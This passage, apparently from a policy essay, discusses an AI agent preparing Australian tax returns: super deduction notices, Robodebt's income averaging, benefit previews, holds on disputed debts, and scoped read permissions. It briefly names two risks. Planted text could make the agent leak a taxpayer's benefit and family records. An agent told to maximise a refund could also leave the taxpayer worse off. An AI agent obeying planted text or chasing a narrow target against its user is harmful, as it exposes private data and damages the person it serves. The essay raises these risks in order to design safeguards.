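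- **It can stop and ask her to send the notice.** This saves the deduction, provided that she reads the message and acts on it before the agent lodges.

Courts and tribunals have little sympathy for the second option. The SMSF Association, which represents the self-managed superannuation sector, describes a 2023 case, *Nicholls and Commissioner of Taxation*, in which a taxpayer's notice to their fund was invalid because it claimed more than they had contributed by then. The taxpayer said they had sent another notice, which the fund said it never received, and lodged the return without an acknowledgment. The tribunal agreed with the ATO that it had no discretion to allow the deduction.

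An older case is even closer to the agent's situation. DBA Lawyers describes a 2011 tribunal case in which a human tax agent had claimed a deduction for a client who had sent no notice. The client sent one only after the ATO questioned the claim, which was too late.

One solution could be to let the agent send one notice to one fund, for no more than she had contributed and only with her approval. This permission would not let the agent move any of her A$150,000, but a notice still has consequences because the fund pays tax on the contribution. She cannot withdraw the notice, although she can reduce the amount to nil until the deadline, according to the ATO's *Accepting notices*. The fund would also need its own scope check, since the ATO's token would not be valid there.

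Claiming the largest deduction can also leave a person worse off. The ATO gives the example of Christie, a hairdresser who earned A$35,000 in 2019–20 and put A$5,000 into her super fund. If she deducted all of it, she would get no government co-contribution, but if she deducted only A$4,000, she might get A$500 for the remaining A$1,000. Deducting that last A$1,000 would save her only about A$200 in tax, so an agent told to maximise her refund would make her worse off.

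It is therefore better for the agent to ask, and for the ATO to refuse lodgment until the taxpayer has answered. Most funds could respond quickly, because the ATO requires them to acknowledge a valid notice immediately unless the member's balance is too small to cover the tax. But the agent can't ask unless it knows about the contribution, and its scope gives it no access to her superannuation records.

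### What happened in Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government raised debts against people by comparing their annual income in ATO records with the earnings they had reported to Centrelink. When it lacked details of when someone had earned the money, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

Benefits such as JobSeeker Payment depend on income in each fortnight, so this averaging created debts that people did not owe. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. He correctly reported no earnings while he was on benefits. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, making it appear that he had hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

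When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt was a data-matching program, not an AI agent. It followed a rule officials had chosen, and no limit on a taxpayer's agent would have stopped it. It also didn't depend on a false tax return, and the man in the example could have lodged a completely accurate one.

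Balancing Family Tax Benefit doesn't repeat this mistake, because that benefit depends on annual income and the ATO's annual figure is the right kind of evidence. The main risk there is that the figure is wrong, while for JobSeeker Payment it is that somebody uses a correct figure for the wrong period. Income data shared between agencies should therefore be labelled with the period it covers and the purposes it is suitable for. An agency should not use that data to raise a debt without the kind of evidence the benefit's rules require.

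Robodebt also put much of the burden of proof on the people it accused, who had to find payslips from years earlier. Someone whose AI agent made a mistake could be in a similar position if the only explanation of a figure were in the vendor's logs.

### A preview before lodgment

The taxpayer's approval screen displays her income, deductions and expected refund. It could also show the return's effects on her benefits and debts. If the agent had counted A$10,000 of wages twice, she would see her family payment fall by A$2,938.05 and her loan repayment rise by A$1,500. Many people would question those amounts even if they had skimmed past the income.

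Much of this preview would be easy to build. The ATO already offers calculators for income tax and student loan repayments, and could run them on the draft return. The family payment is harder because Services Australia holds the information about her child and her estimate. The ATO could send it the income from the draft return, and Services Australia could send back only the expected change in her payment. The preview should go straight to her, since the agent doesn't need it to lodge the return.

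Her estimate would be a useful check. She told Centrelink she expected to earn A$76,800, so a return reporting A$86,800 should prompt a question. Honest estimates are often wrong, which is why balancing exists, so the difference should not block the return.

Any preview of child support would have to stay vague, because an exact amount would depend on the other parent's income and a parent could work backwards from it to estimate that income. A warning that the amount might rise or fall would protect the other parent's privacy but would be much less useful. For couples, the family payment would also remain uncertain until both partners had lodged.

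### A hold on disputed debts

A preview won't catch every mistake, so a taxpayer also needs a way to stop collection while she corrects one. Part of this protection already exists. Services Australia says it will not take refunds or family payment top-ups while it has paused someone's repayments for a pending formal review. But the taxpayer must first know about the debt and ask for a review.

An automatic hold could start when she tells the ATO that the return is wrong. The ATO would mark the income as disputed before sending it to Services Australia, or tell Services Australia about the dispute if it had already sent the income. Because the transfer can take 28 days, an early correction might arrive first.

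The details of a hold matter because a pause can also delay disputes and payments. In 2020, Services Australia paused some of its debt work and, as a result, put balancing on hold for some families. Its general manager, Hank Jongen, said those families could not dispute a potential debt until the pause ended because the agency had not yet raised one, according to InDaily (2020). In InDaily's *Family Tax Benefit recipients to wait months for Centrelink payments* (2020), the welfare advocate Kym Mercer said families had been waiting since July and would have to wait until February to dispute debts and receive their lump sums.

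The agency should therefore keep calculating during a dispute and stop only collection. The taxpayer would see the A$2,000 debt and the reasons for it, and could challenge it straight away. The agency would not collect the disputed amount, and would still pay whatever she was due regardless of the dispute, such as her Part B supplement. A time limit would discourage people from disputing accurate returns to delay payment.

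A hold would not suit child support, where another parent is waiting for the money and would bear the cost of the agent's mistake. It would be fairer to keep the old rate in force for a short time and adjust later payments.

### Permission to read related records

A strict scope prevents the agent from learning about some knock-on effects that it could otherwise avoid. Without access to the taxpayer's superannuation records and Centrelink account, it cannot ask about a notice for a super contribution or warn them about a Centrelink debt.

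She could let the agent read her superannuation, debt and benefit records but not change them. Its power to act would stay as narrow as before, but planted text could lead it to leak much more information. Her Centrelink record, for example, may include her relationship status and her child's details.

A narrower permission would let the agent ask a few fixed questions and receive short answers. For the superannuation deduction, it could ask whether a fund has acknowledged a notice from the taxpayer for the year, and for how much. The ATO could answer without contacting the fund, because funds already must report the notices they acknowledge. The ATO could also use those reports to reject a draft that claims a deduction with no matching notice, which would protect people who prepare their own returns as well.

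For debts, the agent could learn only that an agency is likely to take the refund, not how much or why. The agent could then tell the taxpayer to check her account before she approves the return. She would still have to call Child Support or negotiate with Centrelink herself, but she could do so before the refund was taken.
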